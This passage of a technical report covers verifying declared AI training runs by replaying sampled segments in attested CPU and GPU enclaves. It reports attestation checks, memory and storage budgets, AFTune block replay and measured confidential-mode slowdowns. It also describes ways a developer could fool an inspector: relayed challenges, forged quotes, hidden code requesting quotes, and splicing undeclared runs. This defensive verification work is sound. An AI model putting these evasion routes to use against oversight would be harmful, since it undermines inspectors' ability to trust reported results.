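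A challenge does not stop a relay, in which the host forwards the new number to an honest machine elsewhere and passes off the answer as its own. Relays are a practical concern for key delivery. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) describes work by researchers at TU Dresden, who found that several protocols combining attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, are vulnerable to relays. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product that avoids the flaw, but his advice to check the evidence before delivering secrets is sound regardless.

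For a replay, the key server should encrypt the file keys with the public key p from the quote. A host that relayed the challenge could then pass on the encrypted keys but not read them, because only the honest virtual machine could decrypt them.

### What each party has to check

| Question | Developer, before releasing keys | Inspector, before believing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hardware genuine and in the right mode? | Yes, by the CPU's and GPUs' evidence | The same |
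| Is the evidence new? | It contains the developer's challenge | It contains the inspector's challenge |
| Is the program acceptable? | It outputs only the verdict | It runs every declared step and compares the weights correctly |
| Who can read the keys? | Only the virtual machine that holds the private half of p | No check needed |
| Which files did the program use? | No check needed, since the developer supplied them | Files that match the earlier commitments |
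| Where did the verdict come from? | No check needed | The same enclave that the inspector attested |

The inspector needs to issue its own challenge and get its own copy of the evidence. It should not take the developer's release of the keys as a sign that the enclave is sound, because a developer that wants a false "pass" would be willing to send the keys to an unprotected machine it controls.

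The parties can easily repeat the check for every segment. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues on a TDX server with one H100, producing the CPU's and GPU's evidence took about a second.

### Harmful code and unknown locations

Attestation identifies the code in the enclave but cannot show that the code is harmless. If both parties overlook a bug that leaks the weights through an error message, every check will still pass.

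The developer's training code is harder to check because the inspector is not allowed to read it. It arrives encrypted after the CPU has measured the image, so the measurement does not cover it, and only the developer's earlier commitment identifies it. The replay program should confine this code and, above all, deny it access to the attestation functions. Code with administrator rights in a TDX virtual machine can request a quote and choose 64 bytes of its contents, so hidden training code with those rights could obtain a genuine quote for a verdict it made up.

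Attestation certifies the CPU's model, microcode and launch state, but not its location (Rezabek et al., 2026). A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, similarly distinguishes attestation from custody, meaning who has had physical control of the machine. An inspector could therefore believe that the replay is running in a jointly guarded room while receiving valid quotes from a machine in the developer's own laboratory.

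The parties can narrow this gap by recording the identities of the CPU platform and GPUs when they install the machine. Kostal and colleagues' format includes a number that identifies the physical CPU platform, and each GPU's device identity certificate is unique. If the identities in later evidence match the record, the replay is running on the machine that the parties inspected. They still need seals, cameras or guards to know that nobody has moved or opened it.

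### Online services and offline checks

By default, the checks depend on services that Intel and Nvidia run. With Intel's Trust Authority (Intel, 2026), a client in the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPUs and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, and issues a single signed result that includes Nvidia's answer. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result. The challenge can also expire during a long delay, and the parties then have to start again.

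Even if rival states trust the chipmakers, they may not want Nvidia or Intel to learn when a replay happens or be able to block it. Checking attestation locally only partly removes the dependence on these companies. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a checker that compares the measurements on the user's own machine but still contacts Nvidia for reference values and revocation status. Intel's local option has the same limitation. Nvidia has since deprecated that checker in favour of a newer development kit, and Nvidia's *Attestation SDK C++* lists a way to load reference values from local files.

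Reference files are easy to save because Nvidia signs them and each one applies to a fixed version. Revocation status is harder to save because the query normally includes a random number that the answer must repeat to prove it is new, so a saved answer cannot match a later query. Accepting saved answers anyway would let whoever controls them keep presenting a GPU as "good" after Nvidia had revoked its certificate. The parties could download the answers together just before they disconnect the machine and agree on how long to accept them.

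Intel's list of secure firmware versions has the same problem. Kostal and colleagues' format records which edition of the list the checker used, so either party can notice if that edition was out of date.

### Several GPUs and switches

Each GPU signs its own report, even when eight are assigned to one virtual machine. Intel's service accepts up to eight reports in one request and returns a single true-or-false value for the group, along with separate details for each GPU. The parties should read these details, count the GPUs and compare their identifiers with those recorded at installation.

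A Hopper server in protected PCIe mode needs twelve device reports, one for each of its eight GPUs and four switches, in addition to the CPU's quote. Nvidia supplies a separate checking program for this mode. On Blackwell, where the switches don't need to be trusted, the eight GPU reports are enough.

The combined format from Kostal and colleagues fits a multi-GPU replay poorly. It assumes that the GPUs do not share secrets over NVLink, which they do constantly when training one model together. A "true" in the format's binding field would therefore not verify the links between GPUs. The format also assumes fixed hardware, so adding a GPU means attesting everything again.

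### Failures and how each one shows

A check can fail even if nobody cheated. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns of a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatch in measurement record 9, and advises fully stopping the virtual machine. The parties should agree beforehand how often the operator may retry, with a new challenge each time. Most of the GPU errors below correspond to error codes that Nvidia documents for its development kit.

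| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The host sends old evidence | The challenge does not match |
| Someone has altered a GPU report | Invalid signature |
| The GPU is not a genuine Nvidia product | The certificate chain fails |
| Nvidia has revoked a certificate | The revocation status is something other than "good" |
| The GPU runs unexpected firmware | The measurements or firmware identifiers do not match |
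| The checker has the wrong reference file | The driver or VBIOS version does not match |
| The image contains a modified Nvidia driver | GPU attestation passes; only the CPU's measurement differs |
| The virtual machine runs in debug mode | The debug field in the CPU's quote is "true" |
| The CPU's firmware has known weaknesses | The firmware status is "OutOfDate", possibly under a favourable overall status |
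| Nvidia's online service is down | Intel returns an error and no result |
| A GPU or switch is missing from the evidence | The number of reports is too low |
| Someone has cleared the GPU's ready flag after attestation | The driver fails to load |
| The machine is not the one the parties inspected | The platform or GPU identifiers differ from the record; without a record, nothing shows |
| The agreed program has a flaw | Nothing shows |
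| An attacker forges the CPU's quote and borrows a GPU report | Nothing shows, unless the forger gets an identifier wrong |

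## Fitting the replayed segment into protected memory

Once the enclave has the keys, the replay program decrypts the checkpoint and loads it into GPU memory. A model that fits on a GPU for inference may be far too large to train there, because training also stores several other numbers for each weight.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most large language models train in mixed precision. The GPU uses fast 16-bit numbers for the predictions and gradients, but 32-bit numbers for the weight updates, many of which are too small to register in 16 bits. The usual optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam that keeps the same two running averages. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a way of dividing this memory among GPUs, gives the sum in bytes for a model with P parameters (weights):

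M = 2P + 2P + 4P + 4P + 4P = 16P

Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, applies the same sum to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
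| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

Sixteen bytes per parameter is common, but some training setups need more or less. According to *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024), Llama 3 and the training library Megatron-LM add up gradients in 32 bits, which raises the total to at least 18 bytes. *M+Adam* (2026) lists AdamW with 16-bit averages at 10 bytes, or 12 if the program also keeps separate working weights. In low-rank fine-tuning, most weights never change and need only their two working bytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes little more than 140 GB. A replay has to use the same number formats as the original run because other formats would round differently, so the developer should declare those formats before the parties choose hardware.

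The sum leaves out activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass (computing the predictions), which the GPU keeps until it has computed the gradients. Their size depends on the batch size, text length and model design. If they do not fit, the program can discard them and recompute them when needed, which takes extra time. It can also process the batch in smaller parts and add up the gradients, but this changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

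### What fits on which hardware

| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter, before activations |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 80 GB | 5 billion parameters |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 6 billion |
| One B200 | 183 GB | 11 billion |
| One B300 | 287 GB | 18 billion |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 40 billion |
| Eight B200s | 1,464 GB | 91 billion |
| Eight B300s | 2,294 GB | 143 billion |

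The B200 figure is the usable memory that Asad and Grunseid measured. The B300 figure is converted from the 267 GiB that *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports for each GPU of a confidential computing server. Confidential mode itself takes very little memory. Asad and Grunseid found that it reserves 700 MB on a B200 for the driver's own data, regardless of the workload. This matters only if the original run nearly filled its GPUs.

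A 70-billion-parameter model therefore exceeds the memory of eight H100s by 480 GB but fits on eight B200s, with 43 GB left on each GPU for activations. This assumes the GPUs divide the weights, gradients and optimizer state among themselves. In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of all three and processes a different part of the batch, so eight GPUs can't train a larger model than one can. The method from *ZeRO* gives each GPU an eighth of this data, or 140 GB, and collects each layer's full weights just before the GPUs use them. Mehta calculates that this increases traffic between GPUs by half.

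A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 TB of memory. Eleven B200 servers provide 16.1 TB, which leaves only about 1 GB per GPU for activations. A real replay would therefore need more servers and would have to protect the traffic between them.

Replaying a shorter segment saves time but does not help fit the replay into protected memory, because even a single training step needs all the weights and all the optimizer state.

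### Loading once and offloading every step

Loading a checkpoint takes little time compared with the replay. The program needs to load only the master weights and Adam's averages, because it can make the 16-bit weights from the master copy and the gradients start out empty. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this comes to 840 GB, or 105 GB for each of eight GPUs. At the roughly 10 GB/s per GPU that Asad and Grunseid measured on the encrypted path, loading takes about 10 seconds. At the 3.5 GB/s they report from another test, it would take 30 seconds.

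Poor loading software can make this much slower. Yin and Wang loaded a 59 GiB model into a single B300 in 287 seconds with the default loader and 8.4 seconds with their tuned version. At the default loader's rate, 105 GB per GPU would take about eight minutes, which is still acceptable for a segment that runs for hours.

The tuned loader is faster because it opens several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions between a program and the GPU. A single context reached 11 GB/s on the B300, and many processes together reached 34 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid found no gain from adding CPU threads, but they tested threads within one context, so their result is compatible with this speedup.

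One option for training a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s is offloading, which keeps part of the training state in the CPU's memory and moves it to the GPU whenever a step needs it. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes training models ten times larger on a single GPU this way. In confidential mode, however, offloading has to move this data through the encrypted path at every step.

Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion parameters on eight protected B200s, and each step took 15.8 seconds. The master weights and averages of such a model come to 492 GB, or about 61 GB per GPU. Moving them in and back out at 10 GB/s would add about 12 seconds to every step. A larger batch would reduce the transfer's share of the step time, because it lengthens only the computation.

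Training software normally hides the delay from such transfers by computing at the same time. This is harder in confidential mode, where Yin and Wang found that a copy meant to run in the background blocks the program until the copy finishes.

The program could also run the optimizer on the CPU. Only the gradients would then leave the GPU and only the new 16-bit weights would return, so each step of the 70-billion-parameter model would transfer 280 GB instead of 1,680 GB. But the CPU may round differently from the GPU that did the original update, which would require a wider tolerance.

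*PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of offloading during low-rank fine-tuning on a confidential H100. Throughput fell by 36.2 percent for a model with 30 billion parameters and by 14.0 percent for one with 13 billion. PipeLLM predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts them in advance, which kept the throughput loss below 19.6 percent in tests of both fine-tuning and inference. The prediction should work well in a replay, because training goes through the layers in a fixed order. Still, where the weights fit on the GPU, it is better to keep them there, as Asad and Grunseid advise.

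### Cutting a run by layers as well as steps

If the whole model does not fit in protected memory, the parties can replay a few layers at a time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system that does this. It is built for a customer who pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the customer's data, when the provider will not reveal the weights. The provider corresponds to the developer and the customer to the inspector, except that the customer knows the training data.

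In the forward pass, each layer of a neural network receives activations from the previous layer and passes new ones to the next. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, each layer passes a gradient back to the previous layer. A group of neighbouring layers therefore exchanges data with the rest of the model only at its two edges. Anyone who has the activations and gradients at those edges, along with the group's weights and optimizer state, can recompute everything in between without the other layers.

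AFTune divides both the layers and the training steps into groups. A block is one group of layers over one group of steps. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so with blocks of four layers and eight steps, a run of 128 steps has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks.

1. Before any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model.
2. The provider trains the model on ordinary GPUs. At every step it saves the activations and gradients at the edges of each group of layers. Between groups of steps it saves the weights and optimizer state.
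3. The GPU splits each saved array into chunks and hashes the chunks in parallel, and the CPU then hashes the list of results into one commitment. The provider sends the commitments to the customer and keeps the arrays.
4. After training, the customer picks the blocks to check.
5. An enclave on a CPU in the provider's data centre loads one block and checks the arrays against their commitments.
6. The enclave runs the block's layers forward from the saved activations and backward from the saved gradients, updates the weights, and repeats this for each step in the block.
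7. It compares the results with the saved ones, allows for small rounding differences, and tells the customer whether the block passed.

A complete check would catch a provider that commits to false arrays, even though the provider computes the hashes itself. The activations that leave one block are the same array, with the same hash, as those that enter the next, so a provider that falsifies an array to make one block pass also changes the input or output of a neighbouring block. The chain of blocks ends at the published base model and the customer's own data, which the provider cannot change. If the result is false, at least one block must therefore fail when the enclave replays it.

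### What the recording and checking cost

Jin and colleagues gave their CPU enclave 16 GB of memory, the most their platform supported. The table shows their results for 2,048 training examples, or 128 steps. Without AFTune, this training took 114.9 seconds for Qwen3-14B and 62.8 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Added training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
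|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201.0 GB | 21.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131.3 GB | 76.2 s |

Using larger blocks means fewer edges overall, so the provider saves and hashes less, but each check takes longer. Checking all 128 blocks of the Llama run at 48.2 seconds each would take one enclave about 1.7 hours, roughly a hundred times as long as the training. The blocks do not depend on each other, so several enclaves can share the work.

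To save storage, the provider in these tests did not keep the weights at every boundary between groups of steps. Before a check, it recomputed the missing weights from an earlier checkpoint, which took up to 28 seconds for Qwen3-14B with blocks of four layers and eight steps. The recomputed weights must be identical to the originals, bit for bit, to match the old hash, so layers whose calculations vary from run to run need a saved copy at every boundary.

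These figures are for SGD, an optimizer that does not keep Adam's two averages. With AdamW, the Llama run with blocks of four layers and eight steps took 33 percent longer than normal training, compared with 21 percent for SGD. Storage rose to 206.6 GB, and each check took 83 seconds. Jin and colleagues could not train Qwen3-14B with AdamW because their GPUs ran out of memory.

Training a model entirely inside a CPU enclave is much slower. Jin and colleagues tried it with ViT-Large, an image model, because it was the only one they tested that was small enough. Training took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8, about 31 times as long. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, found a smaller slowdown, of 8.0 to 9.2 times for language models and about 20 times for a small image task. They compared the enclave with GPU training under differential privacy, a method that limits each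 example's influence and adds noise to obscure it. Differential privacy also slows the GPU, which may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing which blocks to check

Random checks can miss false blocks just as they can miss false segments. In Jin and colleagues' example, the provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10. The chance of detection is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If the provider has altered only one block, 10 checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it, and the customer would need 900 checks for a 90 percent chance.

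Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a cheating provider does best by altering as few blocks as possible. They argue that a single detection destroys the provider's reputation, so even a small risk of being caught deters cheating, though it would probably deter a state less.

An inspector who knows what kind of cheating to look for can detect it much more often than random checks would. Suppose the provider replaces 10 percent of the training examples. For the Llama run with 128 blocks, checking a random 20 percent of the blocks detects this 35.9 percent of the time. Checking only 10 percent of the blocks, all chosen from those where the data enter the model, detects it 97.8 percent of the time.

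A similar method works against a developer who joins an undeclared run to a declared one. The weights jump throughout the model where the runs meet, so every group of layers contains at least one false block. An inspector who checks one group over all the steps is certain to find one, which takes 16 of the 128 checks in the Llama example. The developer could avoid this only if the undeclared run left some groups of layers unchanged and the inspector picked one of them. The inspector should therefore choose the group at random, and only after receiving all the commitments.

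### From fine-tuning to pretraining

AFTune cannot check a model that already exists, because the developer has to start recording before training begins. It also doesn't check the base model, so every block of fine-tuning could pass even if the developer had trained the base model on forbidden data. A check of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, would have to start from random weights. The developer can derive these weights from a hash of the data, as Choi and colleagues proposed.

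Storage is the greater obstacle. The developer can save weights less often, but AFTune needs the activations and gradients from every step, which already account for most of the storage in the fine-tuning tests. Jin and colleagues' Llama run needed 114.8 GB even with low-rank fine-tuning.

For pretraining, the amount of data would be enormous. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers and pass 8,192 numbers per token (a word or part of a word) from each layer to the next. With four layers per group, there are 21 edges. At two bytes per number, the activations and gradients come to about 690 KB per token, or 690 petabytes for a trillion tokens.

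*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids this storage by checking steps during training. A program records a small fingerprint of the weights at every step and immediately replays a random 1 percent of the steps on the same machine. In pretraining tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. But the trainer controls that machine, and the practical version relies on disguised software and assumes that the trainer cannot alter it. That assumption may be adequate for the paper's goal of making published research more trustworthy, but it is not safe when the trainer is a state.

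The developer could also reduce storage by recording only on demand. It would keep ordinary checkpoints and, after the inspector picked a segment, rerun that segment on its own GPUs while recording the edges. The rerun would have to end close to the next committed checkpoint, and the inspector would choose blocks only after receiving the new commitments. This would limit the storage to one segment at a time, but nobody appears to have tested it.

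### Replaying blocks in GPU enclaves

Jin and colleagues chose CPU enclaves because they are widely available, while protected GPUs are not. In AFTune's Llama run, each block took about half a second of GPU time in the original training and 48 seconds in the CPU enclave. A protected GPU should be nearly as fast as an ordinary one once the block is loaded, so the inspector could check far more blocks in the same time. The original training used RTX PRO 6000 cards, and Yin and Wang ran that type of GPU in confidential mode, so the replay could use matching hardware.

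The larger memory also allows larger blocks. One layer of the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 14 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so a 16 GB enclave could barely hold it. A B200 could hold ten layers and have 43 GB left for activations. The model would then have 9 edges instead of 81, so the developer would store a ninth as much at each step. Recording a trillion tokens would still take about 300 PB, so recording on demand would be more realistic. A segment of 100 steps, at four million tokens per step, would need about 120 TB.

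The encrypted path would not cancel the speedup. For one such step, the activations and gradients at both edges of a ten-layer block total about 260 GB. Loading them at 10 GB/s would take 26 seconds, while the computation would take roughly six minutes at the training speed Asad and Grunseid measured on protected B200s.

Each block can run alone on one GPU, so replaying in blocks also avoids the unencrypted links between GPUs on Hopper servers. For a model too large for any single server, it would remove the need for a protected network between servers.

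Replaying the whole model is simpler if it fits on one server whose links the parties trust. The developer then needs to save only checkpoints at the ends of each segment, not activations. *OVIG* takes this approach and divides training only by steps. Saving evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced its storage by a factor of 1,996. A 70-billion-parameter model on eight B200s is therefore better replayed whole. Replaying separate blocks is worth the extra recording mainly for models that exceed one server or for replays on Hopper hardware that the parties cannot guard together.

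## Estimating the slowdown on one server

In published tests on servers with eight protected GPUs, confidential mode made a training step take 11 to 48 percent longer. Another study reports that training ran several times slower, but it emulated the encryption between GPUs in software. The results vary mainly because confidential mode slows communication but has almost no effect on arithmetic, and some training runs require far more communication than others.

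### Commands, copies and exchanges

A training step runs thousands of small GPU programs, called kernels, each of which does one operation such as multiplying two matrices. The CPU starts each kernel with a command called a launch. In *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, Yang, Sonji and Jog ran a range of programs on an H100 with confidential mode on and off. Once started, a kernel took on average only 0.48 percent longer in confidential mode, because the GPU computes on plaintext in its own memory. Launching a kernel took 1.42 times as long with confidential mode on.

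Asad and Grunseid divide the slowdown into two independent costs. One is a delay on every command or copy that crosses from the CPU to the GPU, and the other is a delay on traffic between GPUs. A rough formula for the extra time per training step is

ΔT ≈ N·a + M·b + C·(1/r − 1)

*N* is the number of launches and copies the GPU has to wait for, and *a* is the extra delay on each. *M* is the number of exchanges between GPUs, and *b* is the extra delay on each. *C* is the time the GPUs normally spend waiting for data from each other, and *r* is the fraction of the link speed that remains in confidential mode.

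The table gives measured values. Those for the B200 come from Asad and Grunseid, and those for the B300 from Verma and Drean.

| Operation | GPU | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a kernel | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Launch a kernel | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs |
| Launch a kernel and wait for it to finish | B300 | 14 µs | 55 µs |
| Copy to the GPU from pinned memory | B300 | 55.7 GB/s | 4–11 GB/s |
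| Copy to the GPU from ordinary memory | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s |
| Short write from one GPU to another | B200 | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |
| All-reduce (adding up data across GPUs) | B200 | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |

Launches are even slower when several Blackwell GPUs work together. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch with eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled between one GPU and two, but could not explain why. Hopper GPUs did not show this jump.

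Many of these delays do not lengthen the step. The CPU normally queues kernels in advance, so the GPU doesn't wait if each kernel runs for longer than the next launch takes. Yang and colleagues found that slower launches had almost no effect on programs with long kernels but slowed down programs with many short ones. Large models spend most of their time in long matrix multiplications, which should help limit the slowdown of a replay.

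Copying the training text to the GPUs also takes little time. A batch of four million tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, is 16 MB and takes less than 2 milliseconds to copy at 10 GB/s. Small copies from the GPUs to the CPU can cause longer delays. Training programs often copy the loss, the measure of the model's error, to the CPU after every step. If this copy blocks the program, as background copies can in confidential mode, the CPU cannot queue the next kernels until the copy finishes.

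Confidential computing adds a fixed delay to each exchange between GPUs and also lowers the link speed. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 µs per exchange on the B300, which kept 89 percent of its normal link speed for large transfers. The H200, a Hopper GPU, had an extra 9 to 13 µs and kept 94 percent. Hopper servers leave their links unencrypted, so encryption cannot cause the fixed delay there. Verma and Drean attribute it to work that the GPU's firmware does for each exchange, but they could not confirm this because Nvidia's firmware is closed.

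The fixed delay matters most for tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among the GPUs. The GPUs must combine their partial results about four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 80 layers needs about 320 exchanges, so a delay of 15 µs per exchange adds about 5 ms. If the program processes each batch in 100 parts, the delay adds about half a second per training step.

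### Training runs on protected GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s with Nvidia's Megatron library. The first, a dense model, uses all of its 41 billion weights for every token. With tensor parallelism and bf16, a common 16-bit number format, each step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it. The second, a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Each step took 2.40 seconds in confidential mode and 2.16 seconds without it.

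Verma and Drean fine-tuned two published models with NeMo AutoModel, another Nvidia training tool. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), and reported the loss in throughput. A throughput loss of L lengthens each step by a fraction 1/(1 − L) − 1, so a 32.3 percent loss makes each step take 48 percent longer. The table gives their results as increases in step time, like the others.

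| Training | Hardware | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 43B mixture-of-experts model | Eight B200s | 11% |
| 41B dense model, bf16 | Eight B200s | 13% |
| 41B dense model, FP8 | Eight B200s | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | Eight H200s | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | Eight H200s | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | Eight B300s | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Eight B300s | 42% |

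LoRA does less arithmetic per step because it computes gradients for only a small set of added weights. The CPU still sends most of the same commands, so the delays take up a larger share of a shorter step.

Yang and colleagues found the same effect when they trained six image-recognition networks on a single H100. Training took 31 percent longer on average in confidential mode with 64 images per batch, but only 6.7 percent longer with 1,024, because each launch started more work in the larger batches. These networks are far smaller than a large language model, but the tests are useful because they exclude traffic between GPUs.

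The results in FP8, an 8-bit number format, are harder to explain. The cause may be that FP8 training needs many extra small operations to keep its numbers within range, and each of these adds launches and sometimes exchanges. This is more likely than Asad and Grunseid's suggestion that FP8 shortens the step and so makes communication a larger part of it, because their FP8 steps took 14.5 seconds even without confidential mode, longer than their bf16 steps.

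Lower link speed alone probably does not explain the whole training slowdown, which Asad and Grunseid attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. In their all-reduce test, the same transfer took 19 percent longer in confidential mode. For this to lengthen the whole step by 13 percent, the GPUs would have to spend about 70 percent of a normal step waiting for communication, which would be unusually high. The fixed delay per exchange and the loss of multicast probably account for some of the remaining slowdown.

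### Why one study found slowdowns of several times

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns. The researchers studied plain data parallelism, in which the GPUs must add up all their gradients at every step. Across six small language and image models on four GPUs, a step took 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, it took 41.6 times as long.

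Nvidia had not yet released drivers for training on several protected GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt the gradients. They checked these programs against a real H100 in confidential mode. The training times differed by at most 16 percent for the image models and by an average of 1.3 percent for the language models. However, they used only one GPU for this test, so they could not check the encryption between GPUs, which mattered most.

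The emulation ran encryption on the same compute cores as the training, which neither of Nvidia's current eight-GPU designs does. Hopper does not encrypt the links, and Blackwell has encryption hardware that runs at or near the links' full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. GPT-2-XL was an especially hard case because each GPU processed only one example per step, so there was little arithmetic to offset the time spent exchanging all the gradients.

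The study is still useful for showing how quickly small exchanges add up. GPUs usually add gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs and k all-reduces per step, the number of encryption and decryption operations, each including an integrity check, is

E = 4k(n − 1)

GPT-2-XL used 142 all-reduces per step, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. Lee and colleagues cut the all-reduces to nine by grouping the gradients into larger pieces, and the slowdown fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times. Dividing the weights and gradients among the GPUs, as *ZeRO* does, reduced the slowdown further. With this method on two GPUs, a step took only 21 percent longer.

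### Choosing a figure for planning

For full training of a large model on eight GPUs, the parties should plan for steps to take 10 to 30 percent longer, and for LoRA, up to 50 percent longer. These ranges are only a starting point, because nobody has run the same training job on both B200s and H200s or with both sets of software. The Llama runs used SQuAD, a collection of short reading exercises, so their steps may have contained less arithmetic than typical pretraining steps.

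Small differences between the figures mean little. Verma and Drean ran each training job once per mode and took the median over roughly 80 to 100 steps. Asad and Grunseid give one step time per mode, and they warn that earlier jobs can leave a GPU in a bad state. In one of their early tests, this made a 2 percent slowdown look like 16 percent, so they now restart the system before every measurement.

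Both sets of eight-GPU results come from companies that sell confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Verma and Drean at Tinfoil, which runs AI models in enclaves for its customers. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that the slowdown is small, although Tinfoil published losses as high as 32 percent. The Yang and Lee groups work at universities, but neither tested real confidential mode on several GPUs.

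The low overheads often quoted for confidential computing are for inference and should not be used to plan a replay. Inference has no gradients to exchange, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that training moves far more data. That paper measured an overhead of less than 10 percent for inference on an H100. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found less than 7 percent for most typical queries on a single GPU, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 percent on B300s with specially adapted software. Other inference results are much higher. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found throughput gaps of about 11 to 21 percent, and *EnclaveX* reports 35 to 63 percent on an H200.

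A short trial gives a better estimate than any published figure. The developer can run its training code on the replay server with random weights and dummy text, first with confidential mode off and then with it on. The speed of a dense model hardly depends on the values of its weights, so the trial doesn't need the real ones and reveals no secrets. A mixture-of-experts model needs more care because its weights determine which GPUs receive the most tokens. The trial should start from a fresh boot, skip the first few steps and time the rest with an ordinary clock, because CUDA's event timer is unreliable in confidential mode.

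### Settings that reduce the slowdown

The most effective way to reduce launch delays is a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of kernels once and then starts them all with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a synthetic program that made about 181 launches per step. A step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode when the program launched each kernel separately, and 1.04 times as long when it used a graph. Graphs work best when every step has the same shape, so they are harder to use when the text length or the number of tokens per expert varies.

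A company that wants faster training can adjust many other settings, but fewer of them can change in a replay, which has to reproduce the original calculation closely. Some settings change the order in which the GPUs add numbers, which changes the rounding.

| Change | How it helps | Can the replay make this change? |
|---|---|---|
| Use CUDA graphs | Fewer launches | Usually, if the graph runs the same kernels in the same order |
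| Copy from ordinary memory | Avoids the slow pinned path on Blackwell | Yes |
| Read the loss back less often | Fewer blocked copies | Yes |
| Avoid unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU on demand | Avoids encrypted transfers in the middle of a kernel | Yes, if everything fits on the GPU |
| Merge small kernels into larger ones | Fewer launches | Only if the results stay close enough |
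| Process more examples at once on each GPU | More arithmetic per launch and exchange | It may change the rounding |
| Group gradients into larger pieces | Fewer exchanges | It may change the rounding |
| Use less tensor parallelism | Fewer and smaller exchanges | It may change the rounding |
| Use bf16 instead of FP8 | A smaller slowdown in one test | No, unless the original run used bf16 |

Unified memory can be extremely slow in confidential mode. Yang and colleagues found that kernels using it in that mode took on average 189 times as long as ordinary kernels outside confidential mode. Pinned memory normally makes copies faster, and many training programs request it by default. In confidential mode on the H100, Yang and colleagues found that it was about as fast as ordinary memory, at roughly 3 GB/s, but on the B300 it was slower.

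A replay must use the same total batch size as the declared run. Changing it would change which examples contribute to each update, so the replay would no longer test that run. The replay can only change how many of those examples each GPU processes at a time.

A developer who expects an inspection can choose larger gradient groups and modest tensor parallelism before the original run. These settings would then be part of the declared configuration, so the replay could use them without any extra rounding difference. This is worthwhile only if the settings add little computing time to ordinary training, because the original run uses far more computing time than the replay.

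### A time budget for the replay

Suppose the original run had 100,000 steps of 13.95 seconds each, so it took about 16 days. The inspector picks a segment of 1,000 steps. Replaying it on the same number of GPUs would take 3.9 hours in ordinary mode and 4.4 hours in confidential mode, at 15.8 seconds per step. The extra half hour is 0.13 percent of the original run's duration.

If the parties replay a fraction q of the steps and confidential mode lengthens each step by a fraction s, the replay takes q(1 + s) times the original training time. Confidential mode adds only q·s times the original training time.

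| Slowdown | Time for 1,000 steps | Share of the original training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 hours | 1.00% |
| 13% | 4.4 hours | 1.13% |
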